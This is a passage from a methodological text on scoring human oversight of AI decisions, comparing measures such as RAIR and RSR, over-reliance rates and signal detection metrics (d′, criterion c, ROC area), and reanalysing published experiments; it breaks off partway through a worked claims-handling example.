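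In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Readers can easily miss that, by the paper's definitions, these percentages cover only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The 26% therefore leaves out cases in which a doctor independently made the same mistake as the AI, although the patient would still have the wrong diagnosis.

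### Why RAIR and RSR leave out cases of agreement

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) introduced RAIR and RSR, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller account. Both papers exclude every case in which the AI confirms the initial answer, which removes 64 out of 100 cases in the dataset above.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the overseer's first answer matches the AI's, for two reasons. If the overseer keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the overseer rejects it, it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word for what happened. When the shared answer was wrong and the overseer then finds the right one, Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, which they don't measure.

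In an example from the 2022 paper, an AI answers ten of 20 questions correctly, and so does a person working alone. Suppose eight of the person's right answers are on questions the AI also gets right. If the score includes questions where the two already agreed, the person will score well on questions with right advice, perhaps without having judged the advice at all.

Suppose the questions in this example have two choices and the overseer ignores the AI completely. The overseer would still count as accepting eight of the ten right outputs and eight of the ten wrong ones, so over-reliance across all cases is 80%. If the overseer's right answers had instead fallen on two questions the AI got right and eight it got wrong, over-reliance would be 20%, even though the AI still had no influence. RAIR is 0% and RSR is 100% in both versions, which correctly describes someone who never changes their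 mind.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that it also matters ethically whether an AI talked a person out of a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. That seems correct for research on persuasion or for deciding who is to blame, but the distinction matters less for oversight, because the purpose of a check is to stop errors whatever their origin. Eleven wrong outputs got past the overseer in the dataset, and RSR reflects only three of them.

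Both ratios also leave out cases where the overseer and the AI are wrong in different ways, which can happen when a task has more than two choices. RAIR counts only cases where the AI's output is right, and RSR only cases where the overseer's initial answer is right, so neither counts an overseer who swaps one wrong answer for another. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study chose among four diagnoses, so the study's over-reliance figure can include such swaps, and subtracting it from 100% would not give RSR.

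### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested the two ratios on a task that people find hard, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Crowd workers had written the fake reviews for an existing research dataset, which supplied the correct answers. The AI was a text classifier with 86% accuracy, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on eight of the 16 each overseer saw. Overseers did not learn how accurate it was. They received feedback on two practice reviews but not on the 16 test reviews, and they earned €0.12 for each correct decision.

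The analysis covers 199 people. After giving an initial answer, 100 of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the other 99 also saw an explanation highlighting the words that had most influenced the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

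The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not significant (*p* = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR in the verdict-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and keep their own answers. They interpret the low RAIR as severe under-reliance, which explanations reduced. They argue that explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

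A calculation from the published averages suggests a different reading of the verdict-only group. An RSR of 71.9% means that overseers whose first answer was right switched after wrong advice 28.1% of the time. A RAIR of 29.6% means that overseers whose first answer was wrong switched after right advice 29.6% of the time. Someone who ignored the content of the advice and switched on a random 29% of disagreements would score almost the same, with an RSR of 71% and a RAIR of 29%. The high RSR therefore mostly reflects a reluctance to switch, and the averages give almost no sign that these overseers could tell wrong advice from right. That is unsurprising if their own answers were little better than guesses, which would also make it unclear what the RSR measures here.

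The readings differ partly because they use different baselines. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues proposed comparing each ratio separately with a random guess, which is 50% in a two-choice task. By that standard, an RSR of 72% looks like skill. But an overseer who never switches has an RSR of 100%, and one who always switches has a RAIR of 100%, so neither ratio is evidence of skill on its own.

Another of the paper's results fits this reading. Overseers who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, both significant at the 1% level. We would expect this if the two ratios mostly track a general readiness to switch to the AI's answer, because trust should increase that readiness.

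The evidence on explanations is more favourable to the paper's claim. With explanations, overseers switched on 38.9% of right advice and 30.6% of wrong advice, so the gap between the two rates grew from about 1.5 points to eight. The lack of a drop in RSR is weak evidence, since the reported test implies a standard error of about four points, and the data would be compatible with a true fall of nine points, as large as the rise in RAIR. The change in accuracy is better evidence. Seeing the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points without explanations and raised it by 2.5 points with them, a significant difference (*p* = 0.02). Switching more often would not by itself produce that gain when half the advice is wrong, so the explanations may have helped people choose when to switch.

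Even so, the benefit was small. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when final accuracy exceeds both the AI's accuracy and the overseer's accuracy alone. They conclude that the explanation group did not meet this standard because its final accuracy, though above the AI's 50% on these reviews, was not significantly above its initial accuracy.

The test also made reluctance to switch look harmless. If the AI had been right on its usual 86% of reviews, and overseers had kept the same initial accuracy and switching rates, the verdict-only group would have finished at about 65% accuracy and the explanation group at about 67%. Both are roughly 20 points below what people would have scored by accepting every verdict.

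### Disputes over definitions

Researchers have not settled on one way of scoring. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten papers take a "traditional" view, based only on whether the overseer's final answer follows right outputs and departs from wrong ones. Ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which uses the measures RAIR and RSR. Two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the decision helped or harmed.

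Use of the individual measures is just as uneven. Final accuracy appears in 16 papers, over-reliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in 9, under-reliance in 8, and accuracy with initial disagreement in only 5. Five of the papers that report over-reliance do not report under-reliance.

"Over-reliance" is the most contested term. In the dataset, it is 55% over all wrong outputs and 25% over initial disagreements with wrong outputs. The appendix to the review instead divides the three harmful switches by all 36 initial disagreements, which gives 8%. This version falls when the AI becomes more accurate, even if overseers treat its wrong outputs as before, because more of the disagreements then involve right outputs. By Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, which uses totals, the overseer slightly under-relies on the AI, because the agreement rate is 79% and the AI is 80% accurate.

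In the dominance view, the 12 cases in which the overseer gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one are "beneficial over-reliance", whereas Schemmer and colleagues call them correct AI reliance. A reported rise in over-reliance could therefore mean that the overseer accepted more of the AI's errors or that the AI corrected more of the overseer's mistakes.

The switch fraction has a similar problem. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues first divide the 15 switches in the dataset by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 42%. Later they use the same name for "deference strength", which divides those switches by all recommendations and gives 15%. They also criticise Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness of reliance" for having only two possible values, 0 and 1, but in the 2023 paper that phrase names the pair of ratios, each of which can take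 any value from 0 to 1.

Some disagreements are about what over-reliance is, and changing the denominator would not resolve them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, classified reported AI incidents as over-reliance when people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This definition depends on how people reached a decision, so an overseer who approves a right output without reading it over-relies, even though every formula above counts the approval as a success. The formulas also count it as over-reliance when an overseer checks carefully and still misses a subtle error, which this definition arguably would not.

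The formulas also all assume that an output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that answers from large language models can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. An overseer who accepts a right answer because of a bad explanation is still scored as having made a good decision. To use these measures on a long report or a piece of code, an experimenter must divide it into claims or steps that are each right or wrong, or set a threshold for how bad an output must be before the overseer should reject it.

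### The case for and against each kind of measure

An organisation can calculate both the agreement rate and the switch fraction without an answer key, but the switch fraction also requires overseers' initial answers. The switch fraction is more informative because it shows whether the AI's output changed those answers. A value near zero is a warning that overseers are ignoring the AI.

But overseers with the same switch fraction can have very different final accuracy. The overseer in the dataset switched 15 times. Final accuracy would have been 83% if all 15 switches had been to right outputs, and 59% if three had been to right outputs and 12 to wrong ones.

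High agreement can also hide resistance to good advice. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians on four kinds of diagnostic task, where agreement rates reached 81%. When clinicians reading MRI scans were wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they kept their answer were nearly seven times the odds that they switched to the AI's.

**Measures of over- and under-reliance across all cases** show how many of the AI's errors overseers accept and how much of its good work they reject, which is usually what an organisation wants to know. They do not require overseers to give an initial answer, so they suit experiments that present the case and the AI's output together, as often happens at work.

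Their weakness is that they combine two kinds of failure. Of the 11 wrong outputs that the overseer accepted, eight matched a mistake the overseer had already made, and in the other three the AI changed the overseer's mind. An aid that made the overseer perfect at handling disagreements would still leave over-reliance at 40%. Comparing overseers on different tasks is also risky, because the result depends on how often their own mistakes coincide with the AI's. The problem is smaller within one experiment. If people are randomly assigned to two displays and both groups see the same cases, shared mistakes should be about equally common in each group, so a difference in over-reliance can reasonably be attributed to the display.

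**RAIR and RSR.** Because these ratios separate persuasion from shared mistakes, they can show which of the two a new display affects. Together they can also show whether the overseer is good enough to add anything to the AI. Schemmer and colleagues derive a condition for final accuracy to exceed the AI's, as long as overseers never change an answer that the AI shares:

RSR × (cases first right, AI wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, AI right)

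In the dataset, the overseer rejects 9 wrong outputs and 12 right ones, so the overseer finishes three points below the AI.

One drawback of RAIR and RSR is their small samples, since RAIR uses 24 of the 100 cases and RSR only 12. Campagner and colleagues object to both ratios, and to the switch fraction, partly because measures that use fewer cases have wider margins of error. They prefer to divide by all recommendations, which makes the estimates steadier but lets the AI's accuracy and the overseer's own skill affect the result.

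The overseer's skill also affects which cases enter each ratio. Suppose training helps overseers get the easier questions right on their own. The questions they still get wrong, the only ones that count towards RAIR, will then be harder on average, and the AI's right answers to them may be harder to recognise. RAIR could therefore fall even if training made every overseer better. The same problem arises when comparing experts' RAIR with novices'.

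Both ratios also require an initial answer, and asking for one can change the behaviour being studied. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people's attachment to their first answers may explain the low RAIR in the hotel-review experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework does not require initial answers.

They also re-analyse an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified everyday images. Asking people for their own answer first brought the agreement rate closer to the AI's accuracy of about 59%, which counts as better reliance under the definition from totals, but it made their final answers less accurate. To avoid asking for an initial answer, Tejeda and colleagues used a statistical model to infer how people rely on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues propose a similar model, trained on other people's unaided answers, to predict what the overseer would have said. Neither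 approach changes the workflow, but the model's mistakes about who would have been right would then affect RAIR and RSR.

To tell whether an aid improves discrimination or just increases switching, it is also necessary to look at how much each ratio moves, not just in which direction. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues wrote that a treatment which raises RAIR and lowers RSR "actually just increases over-reliance", but this does not follow. If an aid led the overseer in the dataset to switch to six more right outputs and one more wrong one, RAIR would rise from 50% to 75% and RSR would fall from 75% to 67%, but final accuracy would rise from 77% to 82%, above the AI's own.

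**Agreement compared with the AI's accuracy.** The definition from totals uses only the overseer's agreement rate and the AI's accuracy. If the agreement rate is higher than the AI's accuracy, the overseer must have accepted at least one error. If it is too far below, the overseer cannot do better than the AI, however well they choose what to reject. In a two-choice task, Schoeffer and colleagues put that limit at twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, so an overseer of a 90% accurate AI can beat it only if they accept more than 80% of its outputs. An agreement rate that matches the AI's accuracy does not show that the overseer rejected the right outputs.

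Schoeffer and colleagues therefore add a score for the quality of reliance. It places final accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible at the observed agreement rate, to 1, the best. At 79% agreement, final accuracy in the dataset can range from 59% to 99%, so 77% scores 0.45. This equals the catch rate, 9 in 20, as it does whenever the agreement rate lies between the AI's error rate and its accuracy. When the agreement rate is above the AI's accuracy, the score is instead the share of the overseer's rejections that were correct. Two groups on either side of that point can have the same score for different reasons, so the catch rate and false-alarm rate are easier to interpret.

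For a study of oversight, those two rates are the natural main result, with RAIR and RSR as a supplement if overseers gave initial answers. None of these measures shows how well an overseer could have done with the information available, an objection that Guo and colleagues raise from decision theory. Whichever measures a study uses, it should publish the number of cases in each of the eight patterns for every overseer, including those in which the overseer abandoned an answer that matched the AI's, so that other researchers can calculate all the measures above. For tasks with more than two choices, the study should also report how often the overseer and the AI gave different wrong answers, and what the overseer did next.

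## Separating discrimination from a general readiness to accept

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the richest display lowered the catch rate. The published figures imply that it also lowered the false-alarm rate, from about 32% to 23%. Overseers rejected fewer wrong verdicts and fewer right ones, so it is hard to tell from these two rates alone whether they had become worse at recognising errors or just more willing to accept the AI's verdicts.

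Signal detection theory measures discrimination separately from a general readiness to accept. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and later applied it to lie detection, jury decisions and medical diagnosis. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

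Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, this usually happens because inspectors become less inclined to call an item faulty, not because they become less able to see the faults. A remedy for one of these problems would not fix the other.

### Two curves and a threshold

The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some wrong outputs are convincing and some correct ones look odd. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs therefore has two overlapping bell curves, with correct outputs on the left and wrong outputs on the right.

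The overseer rejects every output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the overseer can catch more errors with fewer false alarms only if the suspicion curves for wrong and right outputs overlap less.

The theory measures discrimination by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. A second number, c, gives the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

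d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In Excel, the function for this is NORM.S.INV.

A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion c measures bias toward accepting or rejecting outputs. It is positive if the overseer needs more than a moderate amount of suspicion to reject an output, and negative if less is enough.

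| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 | 0 points |
| Overseer B | 70% | 3.3% | 2.36 | 0.65 | 67 points |
| The 80/20 dataset | 45% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.58 | 30 points |
| Used cars, plainest display | 43.8% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 12 points |
| Used cars, richest display | 35.4% | 23% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 13 points |

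In the used-car experiment, d′ (discrimination) barely changed, while c (readiness to accept) nearly doubled. The catch rate was therefore lower because participants were more ready to accept, not because they were worse at telling when the AI was wrong.

The last column is simpler to calculate and explain, and it also gives A a score of zero, but it can change when only the threshold moves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* compares two invented people who try to recognise items from an earlier list. The first recognises 84% of the old items and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while the second recognises 98% and mistakes 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the difference between the two rates is 68 points for the first person and 48 for the second. Percentage correct also differs, at 84% and 74%.

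Signal detection theory usually suits overseers' judgements better than the simple difference, because people tend to have degrees of doubt. The simple difference would be the better measure if overseers either recognised an error for certain or guessed.

### Papers that reverse the signs

Readers need to know the convention behind a published value of c to interpret it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) treat right advice as the signal and accepting advice as the response, so a positive c means a tendency to reject advice. Treating wrong advice as the signal and rejecting advice as the response would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which also reverses its sign.

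As with over-reliance, the result also depends on which cases a study includes. Berger and colleagues include only those in which the person first disagreed with the AI. In the 80/20 dataset, c is 0.58 across all cases, a bias towards accepting. Across only the initial disagreements, d′ is 0.67 and c, in the convention used here, is −0.34, a bias towards rejecting. A study should therefore state what it counts as the signal and the response, and which cases it includes.

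### Confidence ratings and the area under the curve

One catch rate and one false-alarm rate describe the overseer at a single threshold. Asking how sure the overseer is about each output reveals several thresholds at once. Suppose the overseer in the 80/20 dataset had rated every output on a four-point scale and rejected those in the top two rows:

| Rating | Wrong outputs (20) | Right outputs (80) |
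|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Probably wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Probably right | 6 | 28 |
| Surely right | 5 | 40 |

If the overseer had rejected only the "surely wrong" outputs, the catch rate would have been 20% and the false-alarm rate 2.5%. The actual decisions gave 45% and 15%. Rejecting everything except the "surely right" outputs would have given 75% and 50%. On a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis, these three points lie on a curve that bends upwards from the bottom left corner to the top right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

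The area under the curve measures discrimination in a way that does not depend on where the overseer set the threshold. It is 0.5 for an overseer who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that the overseer would pick out the wrong output if shown one wrong and one right output side by side. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.69 in this example. Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines generally underestimate the area, and they recommend fitting a smooth curve, which here gives 0.70.

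The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the overseer's ratings rank outputs by suspicion. It does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy, so an overseer who says "surely wrong" far too often can still have a large area.

Experimenters can also show such pairs directly and ask which output is wrong. The overseer needs no threshold for accepting an output, so the percentage correct is a fair measure of discrimination, as long as the overseer does not favour one position. But this method cannot measure acceptance bias, and most overseers in practice see one output at a time, with no guarantee that anything is wrong.

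### When the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. In practice, the widths may well differ. Some errors are blatant and others look exactly like correct work, so overseers' suspicion probably varies more among wrong outputs than among right ones.

Ratings can reveal this problem, unlike a single pair of rates. In the rating example, d′ is 1.12 at the strictest threshold, 0.91 at the middle one and 0.67 at the most lenient. If the curves were equally wide, all three would be the same. Plotting the z-scores of the catch rates against those of the false-alarm rates gives a line with a slope of about 0.77. This slope is the width of the right-output curve divided by the width of the wrong-output curve, so suspicion varies about 1.3 times as much among the wrong outputs as among the right ones.

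When the two distributions have unequal widths, an overseer's d′ can change just because the threshold moved. The area under the fitted ROC curve is safer because it allows for different widths. Estimating that area from d′ alone would have given 0.74, which is slightly too high.

The formula is also accurate only if the threshold stays constant. Suppose an overseer is suspicious during the first half of a session, catching 98% of errors with 50% false alarms, and lenient during the second, catching 50% with 2% false alarms. In each half d′ is 2.05. Combining the halves gives a catch rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d′ of only 1.29, although the overseer's discrimination never changed. Pooling results from two people with different thresholds lowers d′ in the same way. Researchers can reduce the problem by calculating d′ separately for each overseer and each part of the session,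 if there are enough cases, and by withholding feedback that would encourage overseers to adjust their thresholds.

Rates of 0% and 100% cause another difficulty, because their z-scores are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of errors caught and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and right outputs. An overseer who caught all 10 errors then has a catch rate of 10.5 in 11, or 95%. But d′ then depends on the size of the test. With a false-alarm rate of about 10%, catching 10 errors out of 10 gives a d′ of about 3.0, and catching 100 out of 100 gives about 3.9. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science advises changing the test if many people reach these extremes, since it may be too easy or too short.

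Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Beyond Accuracy*, with AI models as overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which were wrong, with customer reviews that always revealed the error. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps supposedly taken to check them. The catch rate pooled across models was 99.3% without an account and 100% with the most elaborate one. In the most affected model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed.

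Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the threshold rather than a loss of the ability to detect errors. That is plausible, but a catch rate near 100% has almost no room to rise with the false-alarm rate. If a model caught 99% of errors at the start, it would have to catch about 99.995% at the end to keep d′ constant. Each model judged only 57 wrong recommendations in each condition, far too few to detect that difference. The experiment shows that false alarms increased, but it cannot show that discrimination stayed the same.

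### What happens when errors are rare

The share of an overseer's rejections that are justified depends on how common errors are, as well as on the overseer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. In the 80/20 dataset, the overseer rejected 9 wrong outputs and 12 right ones, so 9 of 21 rejections (43%) were justified.

Now suppose that only 2% of outputs are wrong and the overseer's two rates stay the same. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and the overseer still rejects 9 of them. The overseer also rejects 15% of the 980 right outputs, which is 147. Colleagues who follow up the 156 rejections would find that only 9, or about 6%, were justified, even though the overseer's discrimination is unchanged.

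In practice the catch rate would probably fall too, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect is hard to reduce and occurs in both airport security staff and radiologists.

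One explanation for people missing more targets when targets are rare is that they set a higher threshold for reporting one. This also predicts fewer false alarms, and Epping and colleagues found both changes when cancerous cells became rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. A higher threshold would leave an overseer's d′ unchanged, while accepting some outputs without really looking would lower it.

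### The best threshold

Being less willing to reject when errors are rare is not necessarily a fault. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold, which in the terms used here is:

β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

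The loss from each kind of mistake is the difference in value between the correct decision and that mistake. The overseer should reject an output if the level of suspicion it raises is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. When the two curves are equally wide, the corresponding value of c is ln(β)/d′.

The next table applies this to an overseer with a d′ of 0.91, as in the 80/20 dataset.

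| Error prevalence | Cost of accepting a wrong output, compared with rejecting a right one | Best catch rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The same | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 10 times as high | 93% | 71% |
| 2% | The same | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 10 times as high | 10% | 1% |

If 20% of outputs are wrong and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, this overseer should accept nearly everything. About 81% of its decisions would then be correct, compared with 80% if it accepted every output. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the overseer should reject most outputs, both correct and wrong, and would catch 93% of the wrong ones. If only 2% of outputs are wrong and accepting one is still ten times as bad, the best policy would catch only 10% of them.

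These recommendations are extreme because the overseer's discrimination is modest. The lower d′ is, the further the best threshold lies from the midpoint, unless β is exactly 1. For overseer A, whose d′ is 0, the best policy is to accept everything or reject everything. If neither is acceptable, moving the threshold will not help, and the organisation needs to improve the overseer's discrimination or replace the check.

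A positive c is therefore a fault only if it is higher than the prevalence of errors and the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake justify. In the 80/20 dataset, a c of 0.58 would be right if accepting an error did about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 2% prevalence, accepting an error would have to do about 29 times as much harm.

The same calculation gives the best criterion under the insurance protocol's payments. A quarter of the outputs are wrong, and catching a wrong one earns three times as much as accepting a right one, so β is 3 × 1/3 = 1 and the best c is 0. In the group that sees only 2 errors in 40 cases, β is 19 × 1/3, or about 6.3. If those handlers notice how rare errors are, they have good reason to reject fewer outputs. A lower catch rate in that group would not prove that they had stopped paying attention, so the analysis should compare d′ as well.

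A warning from a critic should also move the threshold. Douer and Meyer replace the overall error prevalence in the formula with the prevalence among flagged or unflagged cases. Suppose the insurer's critic flags 7 of the 10 wrong outputs and 3 of the 30 right ones. With the same pay, β should be about 0.14 for flagged outputs and 3 for unflagged ones. A handler who adjusts the threshold this way will catch more errors and have a higher d′ over all 40 cases without getting better at reading claims. Calculating d′ separately for flagged and unflagged outputs shows whether the handler adds anything to the critic.

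### Taking advice and judging independently

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to study why people often make poor use of AI advice. They compared two ways of combining a person with an AI. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. In what they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

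They reanalysed ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They simulated the tree by pairing people's recorded judgements, so nobody served as a tie-breaker. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in a fifth to a half of cases.

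The difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | Person who received the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |

Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice are too reluctant to take it and not good enough at telling good advice from bad. Their model based on these two weaknesses correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some with AI explanations and some between people of different skill.

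The averages in the table suggest that reluctance to accept the AI's answer explains most of the gap between the two arrangements. They give almost the same d′ for both groups, about 0.43 for people who received advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers. The tie-breakers did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. They also sided with it more often when it was wrong. Averaging over ten different tasks can hide real differences in discrimination, but these averages do not suggest that independence made people much better at spotting errors.

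The AI disagreed with the first person in 34% of all cases, and was right in 21% and wrong in 13%. Using the average rates, tie-breakers reached the right answer to a disputed question in about 21% of all cases (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), about the same as if they had accepted the AI's answer in every dispute. The tree beats ordinary advice-taking, but on these figures it barely improves on always deferring to the AI.

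The remedy also differs by dataset. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have matched the tree just by accepting the AI's advice more often. For book reviews, people and the AI were both right more than 80% of the time and the threshold was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have been enough. Explanations produced no clear pattern of better discrimination in the datasets that included them.

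Some of these estimates are indirect because, in four datasets, people did not judge the same cases both with and without advice. For those datasets, Berger and colleagues inferred how often people accepted advice by comparing separate groups. When a group with advice moved away from the AI's answer, they recorded its acceptance rate as zero.

### Equal accuracy with different thresholds

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the way an AI presents its help changes people's thresholds even when accuracy stays the same. The 290 participants, all in the UK, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Each person completed ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it. Where the AI gave recommendations, 70% of them were correct.

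One group had no AI. Three groups received the AI's recommendation, one alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation.

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was lower in all three groups that saw recommendations than in the group without AI, by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.21. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, c was 0.09 lower than in the group without AI, which was not a significant difference. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same c, which Benk and Miller take to mean that expertise does not protect against the shift in c. The participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

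In this experiment, the signal is the presence of a theme rather than an error by the AI. A lower c therefore means that people became readier to say "present", not that they became readier to accept the AI's answer. If the AI often answered "present", people could lower their c just by following it. To measure acceptance bias, the analysis would have to treat the AI's wrong recommendations as the signal, and at 70% accuracy there would be only about six of these in 20 trials.

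The short test also makes it hard to establish that the groups performed equally well. If half of the ten trials contained the theme, a single answer would change a person's catch rate or false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points. The shift in c is clear despite this noise, but the experiment could have missed a difference in d′ between groups.

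## Comparing overseers with the best possible use of the AI

A low d′ can mean that an overseer missed the signs of an error or that there were no signs to see. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing overseers with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. Their framework estimates how much better the overseer could have done. It also separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

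### The objection to judging by outcomes

Most studies call reliance appropriate when the overseer accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. But overseers have to decide before they know which outputs are right. An overseer who accepts a sound recommendation to lend, for example, counts as over-relying if the borrower later defaults.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which overseers rely appropriately if they defer to the AI when its expected performance is better than their own. Outcome grading is still standard. All three views of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 experiments depend on whether the AI or the final decision turned out to be right.

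Guo and colleagues argue that grading overseers by outcomes mixes up different problems. An overseer who accepts a wrong output may just have been unlucky, or may have a mistaken belief, such as thinking the AI is right 95% of the time when it is right 60% of the time. The overseer may also know the odds and still choose badly, perhaps for lack of motivation to think the case through. Telling overseers the AI's measured accuracy might correct a mistaken belief, and better incentives might help someone who isn't paying attention, but neither would prevent bad luck.

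Outcome grading can also make the same overseers appear to rely on the AI both too much and too little. Overseers in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues accepted about 61% of the AI's wrong verdicts, which looks like serious over-reliance, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted every verdict. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in earlier studies.

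### The baseline, the benchmark and the two losses

The framework covers cases in which the overseer's initial answer differs from the AI's. The ideal decision-maker has to choose one of the two answers. A person's "reliance level" is the share of these cases in which they choose the AI's answer. In a two-choice task, this is the switch fraction.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Baseline (R₀) | The score from always following the AI or always keeping the initial answer, whichever is higher |
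| Benchmark (R) | The expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each source is right in cases that look like this one, and chooses accordingly |
| Value of rational complementation (Δ) | R − R₀, the most that choosing case by case can add |
| Best score at the overseer's reliance level (Rᵐ) | The expected score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the overseer did |
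| Observed score (B) | What the overseer actually scored |

The two losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

To find Rᵐ, the experimenter ranks the cases by how much more likely the AI is to be right than the initial answer. The ideal decision-maker then works down the list from the top, following the AI in as many cases as the overseer did.

Suppose a claims handler disagrees with the AI on 100 yes-or-no claims. For each claim, the AI gives a reason that quotes a policy clause, paraphrases one or cites none, and the handler can see which.

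| AI's reason | Claims | AI right | Handler's initial answer right | Handler follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a clause | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Paraphrases a clause | 40 | 28 | 12 | 15 |
| Cites no clause | 20 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

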